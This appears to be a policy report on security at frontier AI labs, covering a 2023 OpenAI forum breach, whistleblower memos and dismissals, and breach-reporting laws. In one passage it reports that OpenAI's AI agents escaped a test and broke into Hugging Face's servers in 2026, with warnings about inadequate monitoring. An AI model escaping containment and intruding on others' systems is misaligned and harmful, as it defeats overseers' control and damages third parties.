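Open models had not caught up with closed ones by July 2026, at least in hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by British and American government evaluators. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. In 41 tasks that tested whether a model could exploit recent flaws in a web browser component,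 K3 never gained full control of the software, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20.

Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the evaluators switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results. But this is the right comparison for judging theft, because a thief could also run the models without those safeguards. The gap therefore still made the closed models worth stealing in July, although Woodward and Rogoyski think it is narrowing.

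A lead may become more valuable as models take over research. If AI doubles the pace of progress, as in Anthropic's definition, a lab six months ahead has an advantage that would previously have taken a year to build. A thief with the stolen model and enough compute would catch up and then advance at the same doubled pace. The size of today's lead is therefore a poor guide to the value of security in 2028. Of the arguments that depend on the lead, this one supports strong security most, but only if AI does speed up research this much.

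### Arguments that do not depend on being ahead of competitors

Most of the harm from a theft might fall on people outside the lab. In a hypothetical case, a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, for example through cyberattacks with the stolen model. Security that cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points would save the lab $200 million on average and society as a whole $2.2 billion. If that security cost $1 billion, a lab that considered only its own interests would not buy it, although society would save more than twice the cost. This is the usual economic case for regulation or public funding, and it applies equally to a lab in fifth place, as long as the stolen model enables something that free models don't.

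Theft would also undo many of the safety measures that labs and governments are now adopting, because a thief isn't bound by a lab's usage policy, an auditor's findings or a six-week delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would limit the speed of AI progress, but also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Slowing down uses up some of a country's lead, and if a rival state can steal the model during the delay, it gets the benefit of the work without observing the limit. Supporters of such limits therefore have a strong reason to want security against states, even under an international agreement, since a government could sign it and still steal.

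The effect on recruitment is harder to predict. Researchers who dislike compartments, searches and travel rules can work for a competitor, and the best of them have plenty of offers. Amodei, describing the appeal of the company he runs, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became interested in the practice after recruits told them this. But a researcher who admires a lab for publishing its risks may still not want to live in company housing. The more severe restrictions would probably drive away some good people however large the lab's lead, which is another reason to limit those restrictions to a few teams.

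Secrecy can weaken outside oversight. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. This is sensible for security, but Anthropic also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and there are now fewer of them. The company may also divide a report among several outside reviewers, so that none sees all of it.

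Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. Each is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit. The lab can vet them as strictly as its own staff and have them work inside its protected network, which keeps most of the benefit of outside scrutiny and adds modest risk. Shutting them out would be worse, because only the lab's own managers would then judge whether its security works.

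SL5 requires long preparation, which takes the same time whoever is ahead. This preparation, which includes choosing sites and agreeing on chip features, also costs much less than running an isolated lab, which would often be a mistake at the pace rivals are now catching up. If preparation cost $500 million and a lab had a 25% chance of needing SL5 in 2029, preparing would be worthwhile as long as lacking SL5 when it was needed would cost more than $2 billion. A single frontier training centre can cost more than that, before counting harm to the public.

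## The 2023 OpenAI intrusion and the memo to its board

A board can decide to pay for stronger security only if someone tells it how weak the current defences are. In 2023, after a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging, an employee tried to warn the board that the company's security was weak. OpenAI dismissed him the following year, and he and the company still disagree about why.

### What the hacker reached

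Two anonymous people familiar with the incident told the New York Times that a hacker entered OpenAI's messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where the company houses and builds its models. The Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, in a report that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

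ITPro adds that the hacker is not thought to have obtained training data, algorithms, results or customer data. This is hard to reconcile with the theft of design details unless "algorithms" means code, because anyone who copies a forum post explaining a training method has the method.

Executives told the staff about the intrusion at a meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, and also told the board. An OpenAI spokesperson later confirmed that the company had informed both groups and said it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). The executives did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They also did not tell the public, who found out from the newspaper about 15 months after the staff did.

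### The reasons for keeping quiet

According to the two anonymous sources, the executives did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. That test makes sense for stolen personal data, since customers may need to change a password or watch a bank account, but it works badly for stolen research, which could harm people who have never used the company's products. OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, left out the model's architecture, size and training method, citing both competition and safety. If publishing such details was unsafe, their theft also concerned people outside the company.

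Still, the decision not to tell the public was defensible in April 2023. The public could have done little with the news, and US breach laws mostly concern personal data. There was also little evidence that the AI of the day posed a serious national security risk. As late as June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do society great harm. But she was talking about a finished model, and staff also use internal forums to discuss what a lab plans to build next.

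The executives' reason for not calling the FBI was weaker. They thought the hacker had acted alone and knew of no link to another country's government, so they saw no threat to national security. They may have had good evidence for this, but they have never published it. Private hackers can sell what they steal, and states sometimes employ them. In 2017 US prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence officers with using criminal hackers to break into Yahoo. A company can seldom rule out such a link from its own logs. The FBI was the agency best able to check, because it could have compared the hacker's tools and accounts with those in other cases. The executives could have reported the breach to the FBI confidentially, without informing the public, and they had already told several hundred employees about it.

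The hacker's identity also mattered less than the executives seem to have thought. If a lone individual could get in, so could a foreign intelligence service, as some employees concluded.

A forum can contain information that finished documents leave out. Researchers may discuss there why a training run failed, which would save a competitor from making the same mistake. Their posts show who understands which problem, and therefore whom to recruit. Some posts may link to design documents or name internal servers, and staff at many companies have pasted passwords into chat. Nobody has said publicly how many posts the hacker copied, so the harm could have been anything from trivial to serious.

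### The memo and the dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo about the company's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident that the Times identifies as the forum breach, he sent it to a couple of board members.

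OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report by The Information that he and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, were fired for allegedly leaking confidential information. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, writes that Aschenbrenner allegedly leaked to journalists. But Aschenbrenner says he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document on safety and security, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what in it was confidential, he says, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI (AI that can do anything the human brain can) by 2027 or 2028.

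Much of the story rests on his word alone.

| Claim | Who supports it | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|
| He warned directors about security | Aschenbrenner and the Times | A spokesperson thanked him for the concerns he had raised |
| The board then pressed management about security | Aschenbrenner, who says "apparently" | No specific reply |
| The personnel department formally warned him for writing to the board, and called worry about Chinese espionage racist | Aschenbrenner | No specific reply |
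| He sent an internal document to outsiders | Aschenbrenner, who says this was normal at the time | The ground for dismissal, by his account |
| The memo helped turn a second warning into a dismissal | Aschenbrenner | Denied |

The headline of Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* goes further than his own account. He told Patel that the alleged leak was the document, and that OpenAI fired him for it instead of warning him again because he had already been warned about the memo. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said his concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims. The dispute is about whether the earlier warning affected the penalty. A personnel record might settle this, but neither side has published one or the memo.

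Izmailov's case is some evidence for OpenAI's account, since the company apparently dismissed him on similar grounds and nobody has reported that he wrote to the board. But Aschenbrenner says that a lawyer asked him whether he was loyal to the company, and that OpenAI found the document by going through everything he had written there. A search that thorough would probably turn up rule violations by many employees, so the discovery does not show why the company was looking. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, warned readers that they had heard only one side, although OpenAI had not responded for more than a week.

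Accounts this detailed rarely become public. OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner equity worth close to $1 million if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he refused. A colleague who accepted such terms might not have been able to give an interview like his, so the number of public cases is a poor guide to how often staff raise such warnings.

### How a warning reaches directors

Most security warnings reach a board indirectly. An engineer tells a manager, who tells the head of security, who briefs an executive, who decides what goes into the board papers. Each shortens the message and may have a reason to make it sound less alarming. If three people in a row each passed on a serious warning 70% of the time, the directors would hear about only a third of them. Outside auditors, confidential reporting lines and letters to directors can bypass this chain.

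Directors who receive a warning can order an independent test, set a deadline for repairs, increase the budget or replace the executive responsible. They can rarely judge the technical claims themselves, so they tend to ask the managers whose work is being criticised. By November 2023 three of OpenAI's six directors were also executives there. That month the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, which shows that a board may be unable to use its legal power to dismiss a chief executive.

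Managers can filter what a board learns without lying. They can report a problem as fixed after closing one hole but leaving the general weakness, or give a reassuring oral summary of a worrying document. Peiter Zatko, a former head of security at Twitter, alleged in 2022 that executives had discouraged written reports to the board and shown it selective figures. Twitter called his account a false narrative. If Aschenbrenner's version is right, OpenAI's formal warning was a cruder way to filter information. It came too late to stop his memo, but it would have made anyone who heard about it more reluctant to write another.

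Patel suggested that OpenAI might defend itself by saying that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, but found it odd to treat a company's own board as an outsider. Some filtering is necessary, because directors can't investigate every employee's letter. It would be better to name one independent director, with a small technical staff, to receive such letters.

US corporate law puts only light pressure on directors to find out what they aren't being told. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings major risks to their attention. In 2019 the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose managers had received repeated reports of listeria. The board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. Three years later a Delaware court dismissed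 a similar case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. Even a poor system therefore protects directors fairly well from the legal risk they would face with none.

OpenAI has since created a Safety and Security Committee, but it still depends on what managers pass on. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats said that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives allegedly replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. The lawmakers took this account from the Times and complained that OpenAI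 had left it out of an earlier reply to Congress. It is not clear whether any director heard the warning before the break-in.

### The dismissals of October 2026

News came out on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three more safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

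OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The lawmakers' letter says OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected a leak of model designs.

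Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak said elsewhere that OpenAI had told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which had been his job. The letter says he followed policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check what a model is doing. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and discussed the work with board members and senior executives. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

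Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, describes the three as having fought to let outsiders look at the company's systems. This would give OpenAI a motive to remove them, but it would also give them a reason to share too much. Disappearing messages stop a company from checking what information has left, which is a problem when foreign services want the same information, but they also protect a conversation if someone steals a phone.

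The 2026 cases differ from Aschenbrenner's in three relevant ways. He wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more closely, while the three wanted more outside scrutiny, which usually means that more people see sensitive material. The warning he says OpenAI held against him had gone to the company's own directors, whereas the 2026 dispute is mainly about outsiders, although OpenAI had itself invited METR in. Aschenbrenner could also name the document OpenAI objected to, so readers can form some view of whether it sounds harmful, but the public has no such document for the 2026 cases. Korbak and colleagues mention rumours about a shared "board-level memo" but say OpenAI never raised it with them, so there is no good basis for treating the case as another punishment for writing to the board.

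Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons it can't describe without revealing more. But it could have given each of the three a written explanation, and according to the letter, the uncertainty has left their former colleagues afraid to speak. A lab that wants early warning of theft should worry about that fear even if every dismissal was justified.

### What whistleblower law protects

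California law protects employees from dismissal when they report wrongdoing to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), says it does not protect reports to private outsiders or the press. Bullock thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have such protection. Nolan concluded from what was known in early October that the three researchers were unlikely to qualify for protection.

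The state's general whistleblower statute covers employees who tell the right person only if they also reasonably believe that they are reporting a violation of the law. In 2023 no law specifically required OpenAI to protect its research from spies, so the statute might not have covered Aschenbrenner's memo even though it went to directors. The day after his interview came out, a group of current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger protections, and many said they feared retaliation.

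SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, has since closed part of this gap. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person at the company. Because large developers must follow their published security frameworks, an employee could report that a lab had failed to follow its own commitments on protecting weights. But a warning about a stolen training recipe might not count, since the act defines a catastrophic risk by mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

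Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports and share them every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This requirement comes closest to guaranteeing that a memo reaches a board. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. That rule suits disputes like Aschenbrenner's, in which the employee says the report made the penalty worse and the company cites a separate offence.

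Federal trade secret law also protects employees from liability when they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't by itself protect them from being fired. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. A written promise in employment contracts could cover cases that the statutes don't, if it specified which outsiders staff may talk to and what information they must withhold.

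### The case for and against publishing memos

The best reason to publish a security memo is that its private readers may be the wrong people to judge it. Directors may have approved the budget criticised in the memo, or work for the chief executive whose plans would be delayed by acting on it. They may also believe a reassuring briefing because they have heard nothing else. People outside the lab would bear much of the harm from a stolen model but have no vote on the board. If the memo were public, independent experts could examine its claims and lawmakers could ask what the company had done about them.

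Managers have sometimes set aside engineers' warnings that proved right. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters, warned in a memo that a faulty seal could kill people. Six months later the seal failed on Challenger, and seven people died. The public learned of the memo only after the accident, and publishing it in 1985 might have saved the crew.

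However, nobody was trying to exploit the memo's confidentiality. Publishing a security memo shows attackers where to look before the lab can act. A lab can change a password policy in a day, but a weakness in chips or buildings can last for years. Aschenbrenner's general complaint was that security was far too weak against states, which a foreign intelligence service would mostly have suspected already. A list of which accounts could read the weights would have been much more useful to such a service.

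A memo also gives only one person's view. Aschenbrenner admits that he was not always diplomatic, and OpenAI disputes his description of its security. To answer him fully in public, the company might have to describe defences that it has good reason to hide. If it kept them secret, readers might believe the accusation simply because it was more detailed than the denial.

People would also write differently if they expected their memos to be published. An engineer who knows that reporters will read a memo may soften it, run it past a lawyer or talk to a manager instead. Managers would have more reason to discourage written warnings. The board could end up with less information than before.

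These objections rule out routinely publishing complete memos, but they don't justify leaving the matter entirely to the company. The public has little use for the name of a badly protected server, but it does need some assurance that a competent person with no stake in the answer has checked the warning. If staff can't get that check, some will go to the press, as the two people who revealed the 2023 intrusion did.

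### Checking a warning without publishing it

Protected reports to a regulator keep the details out of public view and let one body compare warnings from several labs. To act on them, the regulator needs the power to demand changes and staff who can judge the claims. Holding the reports also makes the regulator a target. In January 2024 hackers got into a system at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that held security plans and vulnerability assessments for chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any. A regulator of AI labs could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material at the lab instead of collecting copies.

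In an independent audit, a skilled team could have tested Aschenbrenner's claim by trying to reach OpenAI's weights and research from an ordinary employee's account. The result would have been more useful to directors than an argument between him and his managers. Auditors should report directly to the board, and management should not be able to narrow the audit's scope or end the contract alone. Auditors also need enough time. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days inside the company, and critics thought the time and access too limited.

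The public can learn from a redacted summary that a warning exists and how serious it was, but a company that does its own redacting will be tempted to remove embarrassing passages along with dangerous ones. Federal agencies received Zatko's full complaint about Twitter, and the public saw a redacted version that was still detailed enough for Congress to question him about it. For an AI lab, the auditor could write the summary after the lab had fixed the urgent problems, and the lab could object only to specific details that would help an attacker.

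Recording how the board responds to serious warnings is the easiest of these measures, and labs could adopt it immediately. Directors would have to note when they received a warning, whom they asked to check it, what they decided and the deadline for management to act. The record would stay confidential unless a regulator or court asked for it. Directors and their lawyers might word it cautiously, but an entry with a date and a deadline would still make the warning hard to ignore or deny. If OpenAI's board had kept such a record in 2023, an investigator could now find out whether the memo changed anything.

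## Who must be told after a breach

Whether a company must tell anyone outside the company about a breach depends on several reporting laws, most of which legislators wrote for purposes other than countering espionage. The AI laws of California and New York focus on physical harm, securities law protects investors, and privacy law protects people whose personal data has leaked.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Public? | Maximum penalty |
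|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Theft of weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain losses of control or deception by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Only in anonymised yearly summaries | $1 million per violation |
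| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority | Only in anonymised yearly summaries | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, in force | Serious incidents; under the code, also theft of weights | Without undue delay; five days for theft of weights under the code | The EU's AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Not normally | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
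| US securities rule (Item 1.05), in force | A cyber incident that a listed company considers material | Four business days after the company decides this | Investors, through a public database | Yes | No fixed sum; regulators' penalties and shareholder lawsuits |
| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA), final rule pending | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | No | No fixed fine; subpoenas and court action |
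| Personal-data laws, in force | Unauthorised access to personal data | California: 30 days; EU: 72 hours | The people affected, regulators or both | Often | California: damages for each person; EU: 2% of turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher |

### California and New York

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer has to report stolen weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copies a model and runs it quietly without hurting anyone, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under this requirement. The 24-hour rule for urgent cases doesn't clearly help, because it applies to a "critical safety incident", and a theft counts as one only after somebody has been hurt.

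Even if someone used a stolen model in an attack that injured people, the developer would probably depend on investigators to make the connection.

The act's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition, which includes thefts of weights that cause "damage to, or loss of, property". Property can be intangible under the act. Staff who manage the risk of such a theft can therefore qualify for whistleblower protection, although their employer would not have to report the theft.

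New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered theft of weights, unauthorised access and even accidental release if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been injured. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the amendment Governor Hochul signed on 27 March aligned some key definitions with California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now includes the injury requirement too.

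New York's deadline is still tighter in one useful way, because the 72 hours start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The developer can't wait for its investigators to finish before reporting.

Both states keep the reports secret. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't get California's reports through records requests, and that even the copies sent to state lawmakers may have trade secrets removed. California's yearly summaries start in 2027 and New York's in 2028.

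### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice also covers the exfiltration of model weights, which it treats as a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that signed the code's safety chapter have five days after learning of such a breach to send the AI Office a first report. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

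This is the only rule in the table that names stolen weights as a reason to report without also requiring an injury. But the code is voluntary, so a company that didn't sign it, such as Meta, could argue that a quiet theft is not a serious incident under the Act. The Act also applies to models placed on the EU market, so it's unclear whether it covers a model that a lab uses only internally, which could be the one a foreign service wants most.

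### What "material" means and who decides

Under a 2023 rule from the SEC, the US securities regulator, a listed company must report a material cyber incident on a public form, the 8-K. National Law Review's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Current and Annual Cybersecurity Disclosures* gives the usual legal test for materiality, which is whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the information important in deciding whether to invest.

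The company itself, normally through its executives and lawyers, decides whether a breach is material to investors. It must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the breach and, if the breach is material, file a disclosure with the SEC within four business days of deciding, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies*. The rule sets no number of days for the decision. Taking three weeks to work out what a hacker took may be reasonable, but avoiding the question is not. The SEC can challenge the decision afterwards, and shareholders can challenge it in court. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies a total of about $7 million for playing down breaches connected with the SolarWinds hack.

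JD Supra's *SEC Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity* notes that companies judging whether a breach is material should consider damage to their reputation and competitiveness as well as immediate costs. This matters when research is stolen. Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* adds that related intrusions count together, even if each would be immaterial by itself. A spy who takes a few documents a week for a year can therefore trigger the SEC's disclosure rule.

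The test favours large companies. Suppose a stolen training method has a 10% chance of costing its owner $20 billion in lost business, an expected loss of $2 billion. That is 4% of the value of a $50 billion company, whose shareholders would want to know. For a $2 trillion company it is 0.1%, which its lawyers could call immaterial. The harm to national security could be the same in both cases.

Five financial trade associations asked the SEC in April to repeal the rule or narrow it significantly (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*).

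### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

While Anthropic was a private company, the SEC rule did not require it to disclose breaches publicly. Since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, it has had to file an 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material. Its annual reports, the first of which is due in 2027, must also describe how it manages cyber risks and how its board oversees them.

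The rule applies no matter when the theft took place. If Anthropic discovered next year that someone had copied a model in 2025, it would still have to decide whether the theft was material. If it had known of a material theft before the listing and left it out of the offering documents, investors who bought the shares could sue.

A stock market listing makes the biggest difference for research secrets. The EU code already covered model weights, but apart from the rules for listed companies, no rule in force would generally have made Anthropic report stolen research to anyone. Now that it is listed, it must tell the public about a theft if the research is valuable enough to matter to shareholders. Google and Meta listed earlier, so they have had this duty for longer.

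### How national-security delay works

Reporting a breach in a public filing can help an attacker. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC rule requires cybersecurity risk and incident disclosures* says that companies should generally keep an incident quiet until they have contained it, and that the SEC's requirement to publish so soon is unusual among reporting rules.

The US Attorney General can postpone a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days for national security reasons, bringing the maximum to 120 days. Any longer delay needs a special order from the SEC.

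A company normally asks for a delay through the FBI, which passes the request to the Justice Department. The company must contact the FBI as soon as it decides that the incident is material, and preferably earlier, because the FBI won't process late requests. The department then considers whether publishing the news would be dangerous, so a lab could lose a very dangerous model and still not qualify for a delay if the thief would learn nothing new from a short filing. Even without a delay, companies may leave out technical details if publishing them would hinder their response.

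A delay in disclosure would be easier to justify if investigators were secretly watching an intruder still inside the network, or if the attack used a software flaw that had no fix yet. In 2024 the Justice Department twice allowed AT&T to postpone announcing that hackers had taken customers' call records. AT&T learned of the theft in April and announced it in July.

California's personal-data law lets the police ask a company to delay notices that would impede a criminal investigation. The state AI laws have no such provision because their reports are confidential.

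### Federal agencies and personal data

CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, will eventually require critical-infrastructure organisations to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

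The final rule may not cover AI labs. The 2024 proposal would have covered most larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, and would have counted a substantial loss of confidentiality as an incident. Under that wording, a theft of model weights would probably qualify. But many companies asked for a narrower scope, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) suggests that CISA's June town halls may indicate how it will settle key issues.

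Labs that work for the government have further duties. Defence contractors must already report breaches affecting certain sensitive military information within 72 hours. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes similar rules for contractors across the government, which were close to completion in October. These rules protect the government's information, so they would not require a lab to report a breach that exposed its own training methods unless the breach also exposed government information.

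Personal-data laws usually don't apply to stolen research either. California's law covers data such as identity numbers, medical records and login details. The EU's law covers any information about an identifiable person, so it could apply to the breach of a forum where European staff post under their own names. The company would then have to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and also tell the people affected if the risk is high.

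### Three cases

The table shows how these rules apply to three breaches if no government data is involved. "Listed" means the developer's shares trade on a US exchange.

| Rule | Technical discussions stolen from a staff forum | Hidden microphone in a meeting room | Weights copied, no known injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably not | No | Yes, for a signatory whose model is on the EU market |
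| SEC rule, if listed | Only if material | Probably not | Almost certainly, for a leading model |
| CIRCIA, once in force | Possibly | No | Probably, if it covers the lab |
| Personal-data laws | Only if the posts put someone at risk | Probably not | No |
| **Who must be told now** | Unlisted: usually nobody. Listed: the public, if material | Nobody | Unlisted: the AI Office. Listed: the AI Office and the public |

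The first case resembles the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, and a private lab could usually still keep such a theft quiet. A listed lab would have to judge how useful the posts would be to a competitor, which is hard when it may not know who took them. The theft might matter to shareholders if the posts explained how the next model will beat its rivals, but not if they were about office software.

A hidden microphone can pick up plans that nobody has written down, but no disclosure rule clearly covers it. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event on or through a company's information systems, and a recorder that draws power from a television's USB port doesn't obviously fit. The definition would apply if the person who planted the recorder had also copied files from those systems, as prosecutors allege in the OpenAI case. A listed company can't mislead investors about a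 theft or sell its own shares while hiding material information, but neither restriction requires it to announce that it found a microphone.

The public learned about OpenAI's microphone because the company called the FBI and prosecutors brought charges. If OpenAI had quietly dismissed the engineer, it would probably not have broken any reporting rule.

Suppose a listed lab that has signed the EU code discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that a copy of its model weights has been stolen. Its first report to the AI Office is due by 6 March. If it decides on 8 March that the theft is material, it must tell the public by 12 March, or by 10 July if it receives every ordinary delay. California and New York would receive no report unless somebody was injured. An unlisted American lab that has not signed the EU code could keep the same theft secret.

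**No US law in force in early December 2026 generally requires a private lab to tell the government that a spy has copied its model weights, if nobody was hurt.**

### What the rules miss

None of the AI laws requires a lab to report stolen research. If someone stole the method behind a lab's next three models, these laws would not require the lab to tell authorities in California, New York or the EU. Legislators may have left research out because it is hard to define, and a duty to report every leaked sentence would be unworkable. They could instead limit the duty to research that a lab itself keeps in its most restricted compartments.

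Failed attempts also go unreported. If an intruder gets through three layers of a lab's defences and the fourth holds, shareholders have lost nothing and nobody is injured. But other labs would benefit from knowing how the intruder got through the first three, especially if a state is trying the same method on all of them. CIRCIA would not help much, since the rule proposed under it in 2024 covered only incidents that actually had a substantial effect.

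The deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or decides that it matters, so a lab doesn't miss them by failing to look for breaches. Late discovery can also remove the duty to tell the public. Suppose a spy copies a lab's best model in 2027 and the lab finds out in 2029, after releasing three better ones. Shareholders may no longer care about the old model, even though the spy had two years to use it and to learn how the lab builds models.

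Labs may also be unable to tell whether anyone took anything. Logs can show that an intruder accessed a server but not what they copied, especially if they erased some of the logs. New York's "reasonable belief" standard handles this uncertainty better than California's, which refers only to discovering an incident. But neither standard helps with espionage as long as the injury requirement remains.

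The disclosure rules are also weak on breaches at suppliers. The SEC rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so a listed lab can't ignore a breach at its cloud host. But California and New York require only the developer to report, and a data supplier that discovers a breach may have to tell the lab only what their contract requires.

### Voluntary reports

A lab can report a theft to the government even if no law requires it. The FBI investigates economic espionage, and calling it quickly preserves a listed company's chance of delaying public disclosure on national-security grounds. CISA accepts reports from any organisation, and the form it introduced on 9 November includes a question about whether an insider was involved. Mascellino notes that a federal programme can protect this information from public disclosure.

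The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server, with the government or each other. The act was due to expire in December 2026. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reported that three dozen business groups were pressing Congress to renew it. If the act lapsed, companies could still share information, but their lawyers would probably let them share less.

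Labs can also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A warning through the Forum could reach competitors faster than one sent through a government agency. But it wouldn't reach developers outside the Forum, and a lab may hesitate to tell its rivals which of its defences failed.

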